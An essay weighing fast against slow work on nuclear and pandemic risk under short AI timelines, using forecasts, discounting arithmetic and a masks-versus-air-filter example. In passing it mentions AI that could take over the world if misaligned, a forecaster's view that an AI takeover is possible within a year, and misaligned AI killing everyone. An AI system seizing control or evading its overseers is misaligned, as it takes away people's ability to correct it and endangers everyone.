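# How short AI timelines change the value of slow and fast work on nuclear, pandemic and other global problems

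## The claim, its origin and the forecasts behind it

Projects on global problems vary greatly in how long they take to help. A health agency can buy emergency supplies within months, while a treaty to dismantle nuclear weapons may take decades to negotiate and carry out. Forecasts of rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI) have made that difference more important. If AI transforms the world within a few years, slow work may finish too late to help, or may protect people only briefly before conditions change completely. Some people who set priorities for charities and researchers therefore want to shift effort on nuclear war, pandemics and similar dangers towards projects that finish sooner. Others reply that slow work keeps most of its value, because nobody knows when the transformation will come and some results would outlast it.

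A city preparing for a pandemic could spend ten years refitting its public buildings with better air filters and with lamps whose ultraviolet light inactivates airborne germs. Or it could spend two years buying and storing masks for hospital staff and other essential workers. If both programmes start in January 2027, the mask store is full at the end of 2028 and the refit is finished at the end of 2036. If AI transforms the world at the start of 2032, the masks have been ready for three years and the refit is halfway through. If that happens at the start of 2050 instead, the refit has given thirteen years of service since it was finished, and may well have been the better purchase.

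*Transformative AI* means AI that changes civilisation on the scale of the industrial revolution. In Forethought's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested some markers for it: AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were misaligned with human ones, that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord chose this threshold because people would often want their plans to produce results before it, and events are likely to disrupt plans that would produce results later.

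An *AI timeline* is a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. It is properly a spread of probabilities over many years, though people often quote a single year. The *payoff period* of a piece of work is the time from its start to its main benefits. Ord puts this at about five years for a book, counting the planning, the writing, the publisher's delays and the further year or more before the book has much influence. *Field building* means increasing the number, skill or influence of the people who work on a problem. It usually has a longer payoff period than a book, because its benefits come through what those people later do. A *cause area* is a problem, or a family of related problems, that competes with others for money and workers, such as global health or the welfare of farmed animals.

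### The post and the comment

The last of these terms comes from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. In *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, posted on the movement's online forum on 22 January 2025, Häberli (2025) wrote that the community had split into two camps. One worked on AI safety, the effort to prevent harm from AI systems, because its members believed that transformative AI was coming, while the other worked on everything else and implicitly acted as though it was not. Häberli wanted people in every cause area to assume that transformative AI was likely and to ask what they should then work on. Häberli thought that projects in global health or animal welfare were unlikely to be the best use of resources if they could not survive an upheaval in economies and governments, but added that this did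 not mean everyone should move into AI safety.

One reader answered the question for climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in a one-paragraph comment on the post. The reader would focus climate work on catastrophes that could plausibly happen within a couple of decades, such as extreme weather on several continents at once or the collapse of the subpolar gyre, a system of ocean currents in the North Atlantic. Adapting to such events would then matter more relative to cutting emissions than it does now.

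The commenter wrote that AI probably makes both nuclear conflict and engineered pandemics more likely, so the two fields might remain about as important as before. But the work within them would change. People would likely move away from "long payoff actions like field building", and perhaps also from major reductions in nuclear arsenals and the wide adoption of germicidal ultraviolet light or enhanced air filtration. For nuclear risk, the commenter instead proposed reducing the chance of war, especially war arising from AI-enabled systems or tensions that AI creates, and making societies more resilient if a war happens. For pandemics, the commenter proposed stopping AI from enabling them, building early warning, and preparing to scale up protection rapidly after an outbreak.

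Two considerations support this advice, and both favour fast work. Transformative AI may shorten the time during which a finished project is useful, and AI may also raise the danger in the years before the transformation, which makes protection in those years worth more. The second consideration also gives some value to slow work that is only partly done, because a city that has refitted half its buildings when an engineered virus appears is better off than one that never started. The commenter did not estimate how long each kind of work takes or how much of its value an early transformation would destroy. The commenter also expressed more confidence about field building ("likely") than about arsenals and clean air ("maybe").

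Other readers doubted the premise. One pointed out that financial markets were not pricing in an imminent transformation, and that clever people's bold predictions had failed before, such as Paul Ehrlich's in *The Population Bomb*. Häberli replied that many people now based their views on visible trends in AI capability and investment. Häberli added that the post's argument required only that AI change the world significantly and relatively soon, not that it reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything). In October 2025 William MacAskill drew a different lesson from the same outlook in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), urging the movement to take on new and neglected problems, including the concentration of human power and the welfare of AI systems themselves.

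In January 2025, Häberli asked readers to suppose that AI would reshape the world over the next 10 to 15 years, which means roughly 2035 to 2040. A five-year project would then be near-term work with years of use ahead of it, and even a ten-year refit could finish by the start of that range. "Short" now usually means fewer years. Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner, who observed that a short timeline before ChatGPT meant something like 10 to 20 years. By early 2026, prominent forecasters with short timelines were speaking of five years or less, and many defenders of long timelines were speaking of 10 or 20. Each item on the comment's list of faster work therefore has to be checked again before the list is used today, since an early-warning network that takes six years to build fits Häberli's horizon but is too slow for several current ones.

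### Forecasts in late 2026

Published forecasts from 2026 differ by more than twenty years, partly because they forecast different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes several events that people may mean when they talk about timelines, including the development of an AI system with particular abilities, an effect on the physical world, AI taking over AI research, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. These could be years apart, since a laboratory might automate its research without changing physical conditions elsewhere, such as the air quality in schools.

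The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised the group's forecasts on 10 November. On 19 November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that, according to experts, superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Much later dates appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI specialists and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events.

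| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development substantially |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
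| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Ord, for Forethought | March 2026 | Transformative AI: able to take over the world if misaligned, and doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; about a 1 in 5 chance within five years; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | Artificial general intelligence: outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters |

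The biggest reason the AI Futures Project brought its dates forward was an investigation by METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had produced a less than 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

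Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material could plausibly be read in more than one way.

Lifland and colleagues tried several methods of converting a speed-up into a date. A straight-line projection of AI's "research taste", roughly its skill at choosing which experiments to run, reaches a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. Projecting from workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when limited to runs that match the 1.7-fold figure, and later dates if the runs must also match a slower pace in May 2026. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that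 a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

These forecasters have changed their minds often. FutureSearch, which tracks individual predictions, found that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier at the start of 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported almost no change in August, before the jump in November. Dates that can move this far in one quarter are a poor reason either to cancel a ten-year programme outright or to assume that it has ten years.

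The sharpest disagreement is about the step from automated AI research to AI that outdoes experts in every field. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that METR found evidence of automated AI research but argues that this has no bearing on whether AI will surpass experts elsewhere. Progress in other fields may depend on data from other kinds of work, which could be slow to collect, and Tadepalli argues that the evidence from Anthropic's laboratory gives anyone who already expected this bottleneck no reason to change their mind. Tadepalli also thinks that computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration. Mowshowitz's view is closer to that of the AI Futures Project. Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028 without any effort to slow development. Mowshowitz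 also collects other forecasts revised in November, in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months.

The panel's median of 2050 looks like an outlier beside these, and there are reasons to think it too late. The Forecasting Research Institute closed its survey almost six months before METR published. The median expert in the survey predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This fits a wider pattern. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it,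 and that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Still, a poor record over 18 months gives little idea of how many years to subtract from a mid-century forecast. The panel's test was also demanding, since it had to predict the year when more than half of its own members would agree that such a system existed.

Ord's forecast also predates the METR report, but its threshold is the closest to the one that matters for masks and air filters. Ord deliberately made the forecast wide, arguing that experts have disagreed for years and that many of them are very unsure themselves. In March, for example, Kokotajlo's own distribution peaked in 2028, with a median of 2030 and a 10 per cent chance of a date beyond about 2050. Ord concludes that people should plan for the whole range, with a mixture of quick and slow projects.

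The city's choice between masks and filters depends heavily on which forecast it uses. A filter refit that ends in December 2036 would finish a little before Ord's median date. On the AI Futures Project's figures, AI that outperforms experts at virtually everything could well exist before even the two-year mask programme ends. Whether the masks would then be useless depends on how quickly such AI changes life outside the laboratory, which can't be determined from the November forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher.

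## How an expected date for transformative AI changes the value of delayed results

One way around that difficulty is to assume that the results of present work stop mattering once transformative AI arrives, unless the work changed how the AI arrived. Under this *cut-off assumption*, a city's air filters would count for nothing after that day, even if they were still running. Many people find this too harsh, since some results might still matter after the transition. But the assumption simplifies the arithmetic and sets an upper limit on how much of a project's value an early arrival could destroy.

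Economists already use a milder version of the cut-off assumption. When governments evaluate long-term projects, they usually reduce future benefits by a percentage for each year of waiting, called the *discount rate*. *Declining Discount Rates* (Cropper, Freeman and colleagues, 2014) explains that Britain's rate includes an allowance for the chance of a disaster that would wipe out the returns on every project. Under the cut-off assumption, transformative AI enters the calculation in the same way, though it might not be a disaster.

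### Adding up the years

The *survival probability*, S(t), is the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by t years from now. Let b(t) be the benefit that a project would bring in year t if transformative AI had still not arrived. The project's expected value, V, is then the sum over all years of benefit times survival probability:

V = b(1)S(1) + b(2)S(2) + b(3)S(3) + …

The reasoning is the same as for any promise that may not be kept. If a later reward has only a 60 per cent chance of being received, *Hyperbolic discounting* (Said, 2018) values it at 60 per cent of the same reward today.

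Ord's book, an example from the Forethought essay, is the simplest case. If the book takes five years to produce its benefits, and there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first, its expected value is 80 per cent of what it would be with no deadline. After publishing *The Precipice*, a book about the largest risks to humanity, Ord thought there wasn't enough time to write another, but now thinks that argument was weaker than it seemed.

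The 80 per cent figure applies only if all the influence comes in year five. People keep reading a good book for longer than that, and under Ord's forecast, whose median is 12 years away, influence in year 12 keeps only half its value. For someone whose median is five years away, even influence in year five keeps only half its value.

Early arrival of transformative AI can lower V in two ways. The project may not finish in time and so achieve nothing, or it may finish but be useful for fewer years than planned, as when a city installs filters that would last 20 years and gets three years of use from them. AI can also change b(t) by raising the danger in the years before the transition.

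### A constant yearly chance

The *hazard rate* is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Forecasts are easiest to calculate with when this rate is constant, because the median date then determines the rest of the forecast. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, an essay about the charity evaluator's discount rate, starts from a median 18 years away. Solving (1 − x)^18 = 0.5 for the hazard rate x gives 3.8 per cent a year. The essay calls this method naive and recommends tracking the chance of no major change year by year, roughly as a spending model by Tristan Cook does.

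With a constant hazard and a median of m years, the survival probability halves every m years:

S(t) = 2^(−t/m)

| | Median 12 years | Median 5 years | Median 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate | 5.6% a year | 13% a year | 29% a year |
| Chance that work due in year 2 is in time | 89% | 76% | 50% |
| Chance that work due in year 10 is in time | 56% | 25% | 3% |
| How many times larger the year-10 result must be to match the year-2 result | 1.6 | 3.0 | 16 |
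| Expected years covered by lasting protection that starts now | 17 | 7 | 3 |
| Expected years covered by lasting protection that starts in year 10 | 10 | 2 | 0.1 |

The 12-year median is Ord's. A reply to the Forethought essay on the effective altruism forum gives odds close to those in the five-year column, with a 25 per cent chance that AI research is fully automated within two and a half years and a 50 per cent chance within five. The two-year column is a little slower than the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues, which gives a 35–65 per cent chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. At a constant hazard, that range implies a median between about nine months and 22 months. A two-year median therefore allows a short time for such AI to change life outside the laboratory.

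The fourth row of the table gives the break-even multiplier, S(2)/S(10), which equals 2^(8/m). For a given median, the multiplier depends only on the gap between the two dates, so the same figures apply to results due in years 5 and 13. For a gap of g years, it is 2^(g/m). A project that finishes five years after another must do twice as much good to match it if the median is five years away, and nearly six times as much if the median is two years away. Given the hazard rate, each year of delay reduces the remaining value by about 6 per cent in the first column and 29 per cent in the last.

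How much a multiplier matters depends on how much the available projects differ. Ord observes that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best, and guesses that a best option with a payoff period of five to ten years would still be best about half the time after adjusting for AI timelines. An option several times better than the next easily outweighs a multiplier of 1.6 and may well outweigh one of 3, but few projects have the 16-fold advantage needed to offset a multiplier of 16.

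The last two rows concern protection that would continue indefinitely if transformative AI never came. If it starts at once, its expected length is m divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 1.44m. This exceeds the median because a few very late arrivals pull up the average. Protection that starts in year 10 has the same expected length if transformative AI has not arrived by then, because under a constant hazard the expected wait is the same after ten years as it was at the start. The table's figures for delayed protection are lower because this length is multiplied by the chance that the work finishes in time. With a five-year median, that chance is a quarter and the expected length is about seven years, which gives just under two years.

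Equipment wears out, which changes the comparison between masks and filters. Suppose the city's masks are ready in year 2 and expire after five years, while the refit is ready in year 10 and lasts 20 years. Without transformative AI, the refit gives four times as many years of protection. If the median date for transformative AI is 12 years away, the refit gives an expected 6.7 years of protection and the masks 3.9. If the median is five years away, the refit gives 1.7 years and the masks 2.7. The refit loses more because it may be finished too late and because transformative AI may arrive during its long service life. Under the five-year median, a refit that is finished in time gives an expected 6.8 of its 20 years of service. These figures don't measure health benefits, and a year of clean air throughout a city may prevent many more infections than a year of masks for essential workers.

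They also rest on the assumption that the refit protects nobody until the last building is finished. Suppose instead that the city refits a tenth of the buildings each year, and each building protects people as soon as it is finished. If we ignore wear and count one year of protection for the whole city as one unit, the gradual refit yields an expected 3.9 units under the five-year median, compared with 1.8 if all the benefits are held back until year 10. Under the two-year median, the figures are 0.8 and 0.1. Starting with the most crowded buildings would widen the difference. A treaty that reduces no weapons until every party has ratified it has no early benefits, so the same forecast can reduce the value of two ten-year programmes by very different proportions.

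### Uncertainty about the pace

A constant hazard with a median of 12 years implies a 0.3 per cent chance that transformative AI is still absent after a century, whereas Ord's forecast implies about 10 per cent. Slow work is worth more under forecasts with a long tail of late dates, such as Ord's, because much of their probability falls after the work finishes.

Such tails arise when a forecaster is unsure, for example, whether present methods will lead straight to transformative AI or run into a serious obstacle. If the forecaster thinks the two cases equally likely, with a median of two years in the first and 20 in the second, the overall median is a little over five years. The chance of reaching year 10 without transformative AI is the average of 3 per cent and 71 per cent, which is 37 per cent. A constant hazard with the same overall median gives only 26 per cent. The break-even multiplier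 between year 2 and year 10 is 1.9 for this forecaster, compared with 2.9 under the constant hazard.

The forecaster's estimate of the chance that transformative AI arrives in a given year, if it hasn't already, falls from 16 per cent in the first year to under 5 per cent in the eleventh, because each year without it is evidence that the obstacle is slowing AI down. After ten such years, the forecaster would be 96 per cent sure of the obstacle. If a ten-year project is useful at all, it will nearly always be in the slow world, so the decision to start it should depend mostly on what it would achieve there.

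Economists reached the same result through interest rates. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) considered projects such as slowing climate change, whose benefits come centuries later, when nobody knows what the proper discount rate will be. He proved that one should average the discount factors (the fractions of value that remain), not the rates. At a long enough delay, the high-rate scenarios add almost nothing to that average, so only the lowest rate matters. In the two-world example, averaging the yearly chances of 29 and 3 per cent gives 16 per cent, which implies a 17 per cent chance of reaching year 10, less than half the correct figure.

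Cropper and colleagues illustrate the effect with a discount rate that is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 7 per cent. The single rate that gives the same expected present value is 3.96 per cent for benefits one year away and 1.69 per cent for benefits a century away. They add that this equivalent rate falls only if the uncertainty persists, and would stay constant if the discount rate varied independently from year to year. Uncertainty about AI seems to be mostly persistent, since an obstacle that held up research in 2028 would probably slow it in 2029 too.

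The gain can be modest over a few decades. *GiveWell misuses discount rates* makes this correction for deworming, which GiveWell models as raising recipients' income for 40 years, starting after eight years. That extra income is worth about 12 per cent more if the discount rate is equally likely to be 2 or 6 per cent than if it is known to be 4 per cent. The correction grows as the possible rates move further apart, and current views on AI imply rates much further apart than these.

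Said describes a smoother version that Peter Sozou proposed in 1998. It gives every possible hazard rate some weight, which falls exponentially as the rate rises. The survival probability is then m/(m + t), which falls steeply at first and then very slowly. The next table applies this formula to the masks and the refit, with the same service lives as before.

| | Median 12 years | Median 5 years | Median 2 years |
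|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even multiplier, constant hazard | 1.6 | 3.0 | 16 |
| Break-even multiplier, long tail | 1.6 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Expected years from masks and refit, constant hazard | 3.9 and 6.7 | 2.7 and 1.7 | 1.2 and 0.1 |
| Expected years from masks and refit, long tail | 3.7 and 7.8 | 2.7 and 4.2 | 1.6 and 2.0 |

With the long tail, the refit gives more expected years than the masks even when the median is two years away. The multiplier of 16 depends less on the median than on the assumption that the hazard stays at 29 per cent a year for a decade.

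Sozou's curve is a mathematical convenience, not anyone's actual forecast. With a 12-year median, it comes close to Ord's estimate for dates a century away but puts 29 per cent on the next five years, where Ord puts 20. Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 is a better test because it had a short median and came from someone known for predicting early dates. Ord divides its probability by American presidential terms: 28 per cent for the current one, 35 per cent for the next, 13 per cent for the one after, and 24 per cent for everything later. Work finished by January 2029 would have had a 72 per cent chance of being in time, and work finished by January 2037 a 24 per cent chance, so the multiplier for that eight-year gap is 3. With a constant hazard and Kokotajlo's median, then four years away, it would have been 4.

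The tail mattered in that forecast, though much less than in Sozou's curve. The November revision moved much of the probability into 2027, but it still leaves a 35–65 per cent chance that top-expert-dominating AI arrives in 2028 or later. A planner with a ten-year project needs to know how much of that chance falls around 2029 and how much around, say, 2045, and a median date doesn't show this.

The expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in the spring is at the other extreme. Its median member put a 25 per cent chance on artificial general intelligence arriving by 2039, assuming it arrives before 2100. The panel gave an 80 per cent chance of arrival this century, so the overall chance by 2039 is roughly 20 per cent. The refit, finishing in 2036, would therefore have at least an 80 per cent chance of being in time, and would need to be at most 1.25 times as valuable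 as work due in 2028 to be an equally good choice. The panel's dates are probably too late, for the reasons already given, but a planner who gives them even modest weight will think a late arrival considerably more likely.

### Danger that rises before the transition

The value of a year of protection against nuclear war or pandemics depends on how likely disaster is in that year, and that likelihood may change as AI improves. So far, we have treated a year of protection as worth the same whenever it comes.

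Take a 0.5 per cent chance of nuclear conflict each year, a figure chosen only for illustration. If transformative AI is 50 years away, the chance of a conflict before it arrives is 1 − 0.995^50, or 22 per cent. If it is 15 years away, the chance is 7 per cent. Under the cut-off assumption, the shorter timeline has removed about two-thirds of the problem, and the same goes for asteroids, pandemics and any other danger with a steady yearly rate. (The sum treats each year's risk as independent of the others, and the dates are those on which transformative AI would arrive if no war delayed it.)

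Suppose that AI triples the yearly risk to 1.5 per cent, perhaps by speeding up military decisions or by making one power fear that another is about to gain a decisive lead. The chance of conflict within 15 years then returns to 20 per cent. Nuclear war is again about as important as it was on the 50-year timeline, which agrees with the guess in the forum comment that the field as a whole might keep its priority. As the last column shows, slow work within the field doesn't regain its value in the same way.

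| Timeline and yearly risk | Chance of conflict over the whole period | Chance after year 2 | Chance after year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years at 0.5% | 22% | 21% | 18% |
| 15 years at 0.5% | 7% | 6% | 2% |
| 15 years at 1.5% | 20% | 18% | 7% |

The last two columns give the danger that remains for a project to reduce once it is ready, if no conflict has happened by then. On the long timeline, a project that is ready in year 10 can address nearly as much danger as one that is ready in year 2. On the short timeline with tripled risk, it can address well under half as much. Tripling the risk adds about 12 percentage points to the danger the faster project can address and about 5 to the danger the slower one can, because much of the extra danger passes before the slower project is ready.

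The result depends on when the increase happens. If the yearly risk stayed at 0.5 per cent for ten years and tripled only for the last five, both projects would be finished before the risk rose. The faster one would then be in place for about one and a half times as much risk as the slower one, instead of two and a half times. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous mainly just before it becomes transformative therefore has less reason to abandon a ten-year programme than someone who thinks the dangerous period has already begun.

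There is some evidence on the size and timing of the increase for pandemics. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving problems in laboratory experiments. Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

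A fivefold rise in yearly risk makes up for a fivefold cut in the time available. The chance of such an epidemic is 14 per cent over 50 years at 0.3 per cent a year, and also 14 per cent over ten years at 1.5 per cent a year. If transformative AI arrived after those ten years, the stockpiled masks would have been available for most of that time. The city would have finished its refit just as the period ended, so only the buildings it had completed along the way would have helped.

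The rise may be smaller than fivefold, though. Answering questions about experiments differs from helping a novice carry them out, and a research group called Active Site tested that practical help in a randomised laboratory trial. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak in 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*. They also thought the risk would double if a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful. On that estimate, even a large increase in practical help would offset only part of the value that delayed results lose under a much shorter timeline.

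The danger could also fall again before transformative AI arrives. In the earlier survey, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell back to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also guarded their models against attempts to get round their safety rules and the law required makers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. If such safeguards took three years to put in place, a year of protection before then would be worth about three times as much as a year of protection afterwards. Masks that were ready in year 2 would protect people during the end of the dangerous period, whereas a refit that finished in year 10 would be fully working only after the risk had fallen.

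## Whether earlier work still counts after transformative AI arrives

The comparison of masks and filters has so far treated protection as worthless from the day transformative AI arrives. Suppose instead that a year of protection after that day is worth a fraction, r, of a year before it. The expected value becomes

V = b(1)[S(1) + r(1 − S(1))] + b(2)[S(2) + r(1 − S(2))] + …

where 1 − S(t) is the chance that transformative AI has arrived by year t. If r is zero, this is the cut-off assumption again. If r is 1, the arrival makes no difference.

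The formula assumes that the city would finish its refit after the transition. The city might instead abandon the programme, in which case only a refit completed before the transition would have any value. The table gives the expected years of protection in both cases, using the same service lives as before and a constant hazard with a median of five years. Each year after the transition counts as only r of a year.

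| Value of r | Masks and refit, if the city completes unfinished work | Masks and refit, if the city abandons unfinished work |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7 and 1.7 | 2.7 and 1.7 |
| 10% | 3.0 and 3.5 | 2.8 and 2.0 |
| 30% | 3.4 and 7.2 | 3.1 and 2.7 |
| 100% | 5.0 and 20 | 3.8 and 5.0 |

The refit is worth more than the masks if r is above about 7 per cent and the city would complete the work, or if r is above 46 per cent and the city would abandon it. With a median of two years, the first threshold is still about 7 per cent. But if the city would abandon the work, the refit is worth less than the masks even when r is 100 per cent, because it would almost never be ready before the transition.

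### Three arguments for writing off the later years

People who think r is close to zero give three different reasons. Some expect aligned AI, whose goals match those of the people it serves, to solve the problem better than anyone could now. Others expect misaligned AI to kill everyone, which would make the problem irrelevant. Still others expect so much upheaval that they would rather save their money and make new plans afterwards. Hayley Clatterbuck and colleagues at the research group Rethink Priorities examined all three arguments and concluded that none justifies dismissing whole cause areas.

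The hope that AI will solve the problem is most convincing for research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of searching for new drugs by hand. If AI soon makes drug discovery much faster, work done now will matter only until then, because AI's discoveries will far exceed it.

Before a drug candidate can protect anyone, somebody has to make it reliable, manufacture it, obtain legal approval and persuade people to take it. An AI that obeyed the law would also have to wait for that approval. Delivery can then break down, as it has with HIV treatment, where the drugs are extremely effective but political decisions in the United States have removed much of the money and infrastructure for delivering them.

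Opponents of a solution would have AI too. A government that wanted to keep its warheads could use it to find arguments against a treaty, or ways around one, while its rivals used it to strengthen their case. These obstacles might only delay a solution, and a superintelligent system might find ways past them that nobody has imagined, including persuasion good enough to change a country's politics. But each year of delay between a solution's invention and its wide use is another year in which the older protection is useful.

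The prospect of extinction reduces r in proportion to its probability. A nuclear war would also wipe out the benefits of most other work, and people don't abandon everything else to prevent one. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear weapons, and has since revised both slightly. If clean air would otherwise keep half its value after the transition, a 1 in 10 chance of extinction lowers r from 50 to 45 per cent. Only a chance of nearly 90 per cent would lower r to the 7 per cent threshold. Some AI disasters would leave people alive under a permanent tyranny, where they could still suffer from disease and war.

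The argument for waiting requires only that AI's effects be large and hard to predict. It is somewhat persuasive for projects whose benefits would mostly come after the transition, because better information is coming and little is lost by waiting for it. It is much weaker for work on nuclear war and pandemics, which could happen during the wait. Pausing also loses expertise. A health agency that disbanded its outbreak team until AI's effects were clear might have nobody left who could judge the AI's proposals. And if unpredictability were reason enough to stop work on pandemics, it would also be a reason to stop much current work on AI, since nobody knows what future AI systems or the laws governing them will look like.

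Some of what people learn now should stay true, such as how crowds behave in an emergency. AI's unknown effects on a project may also be as likely to help as to harm, in which case they cancel out and the current plan remains the best guess. But there is often a reason to expect one or the other. For instance, cheaper robots would probably make a filter refit easier later, which favours waiting.

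In a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, Cotra drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same outlook. Cotra expects a "crunch time" in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, and hopes that people will then direct much of its labour towards protection. Before that, Cotra thinks people should concentrate on work with inherently long lead times. On this view, slow work should start first, but only if AI labour can't speed it up later.

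### Judging whether AI could solve a problem

To tell which cases that proviso covers, Clatterbuck's team suggests first identifying the kinds of obstacle a project must overcome: gaps in knowledge or technology, culture, politics and law, and cost. The more of these there are, and the less they depend on one another, the less likely AI is to solve the problem alone. The team then suggests asking how good AI is likely to be at removing each obstacle. AI is best at technical problems with a vast number of possible answers and a clear measure of success, and it will probably lower many costs. Whether it can move culture or politics in a good direction is much less certain.

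A planner should then ask whether AI will also help people who oppose solving the problem. An authoritarian government can use AI to strengthen its hold on power, but malaria has no industry that profits from it and would use AI to make the parasite resistant to drugs. Finally, the planner should consider when the benefits arrive, since a project that helps within a year would lose little of its value even if AI solved the problem in ten.

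The answers to these questions differ sharply among the projects in the forum comment. Finding an antiviral drug is largely a technical search, so AI could make present efforts redundant. Cutting nuclear arsenals is mostly a political problem, and every nuclear power would have its own AI advisers. AI might still help with verification, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that surveillance designed to protect secrets could let countries check agreements that they can't check today. A filter refit needs little new invention but does need budgets, permits and installers, so AI seems unlikely to make the refit unnecessary soon, though it might make it cheaper.

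Judgements about what AI will be unable to do are fragile, since people have often been wrong about this with language models. They also don't show that work started now would succeed. AI may be unable to disarm the nuclear powers, but a campaign started now might fail too.

### Undercut or merely outweighed

Readers of the Rethink Priorities work objected that it had addressed the wrong argument. Even if AI leaves a nuclear project as useful as before, they argued, it might also create a far more useful way to spend the same money. One reader thought this was true of nearly all projects outside AI, in which case it hardly matters whether AI also makes them less useful. Another worried that people would conclude that their current work wasn't useless and continue it with small changes, instead of asking whether they could do much more good elsewhere.

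Clatterbuck replied that the team had deliberately chosen a narrower question, and doubted that AI work always outweighs the rest. Some large projects in other areas could do enormous good that AI is unlikely to achieve in their place. AI could also make other projects more valuable. For example, restricting the ingredients for biological weapons is a good but not outstanding investment while lack of knowledge is attackers' main obstacle, but it becomes a much better one if AI supplies that knowledge. Clatterbuck conceded that the team hadn't worked out which causes would matter most if timelines are short, and that someone should do so very soon if they are.

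One reader also objected that AI might remove 50 to 90 per cent of the value of other work without making it useless, and that this would still justify moving a lot of money. The reader is right about the arithmetic, since a project that keeps a tenth of its value must have been at least ten times as good as the alternative to remain the better choice. This range is not extreme for slow work. With a median timeline of five years, the cut-off assumption alone removes 75 per cent of the value of results due in year 10.

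Clatterbuck agreed that the prospect of AI solving a problem could "take chunks out of the expected value of lots of projects". But Clatterbuck would not assume either that other work becomes worthless or that it loses some fixed percentage of its value, because AI may also worsen a problem or raise the stakes of decisions made now. This is a good defence of nuclear and pandemic work as a whole, but a weaker defence of the slow projects within those fields, which would finish too late to address much of the extra danger.

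The way funders draw up budgets can also reduce funding for nuclear and pandemic work. Another reader proposed cutting slow projects on poverty, animal welfare and climate, spending more on AI, and holding nuclear and pandemic funding steady, but believed that funding for risks such as these had fallen dramatically. Clatterbuck thought the proposal could be sensible and suggested that the fall might have happened because funders put AI in the same budget as nuclear war and pandemics. If the total stays constant, every extra dollar for AI must come from the other two.

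### What reformers could foresee before industrialisation

The industrial revolution offers a rough test of r, since transformative AI is usually defined by comparison with it. In a 2021 exchange on the effective altruism forum, one participant noted that many countries, religions and political systems lasted through the industrial revolution and long afterwards. People who pushed for democracy or the abolition of slavery before it probably had good effects on the industrial world that they could have predicted, and those effects did not depend on changing how industrialisation happened. Knowing when and where it would happen would still have helped the reformers, because they could have concentrated on the countries about to become powerful.

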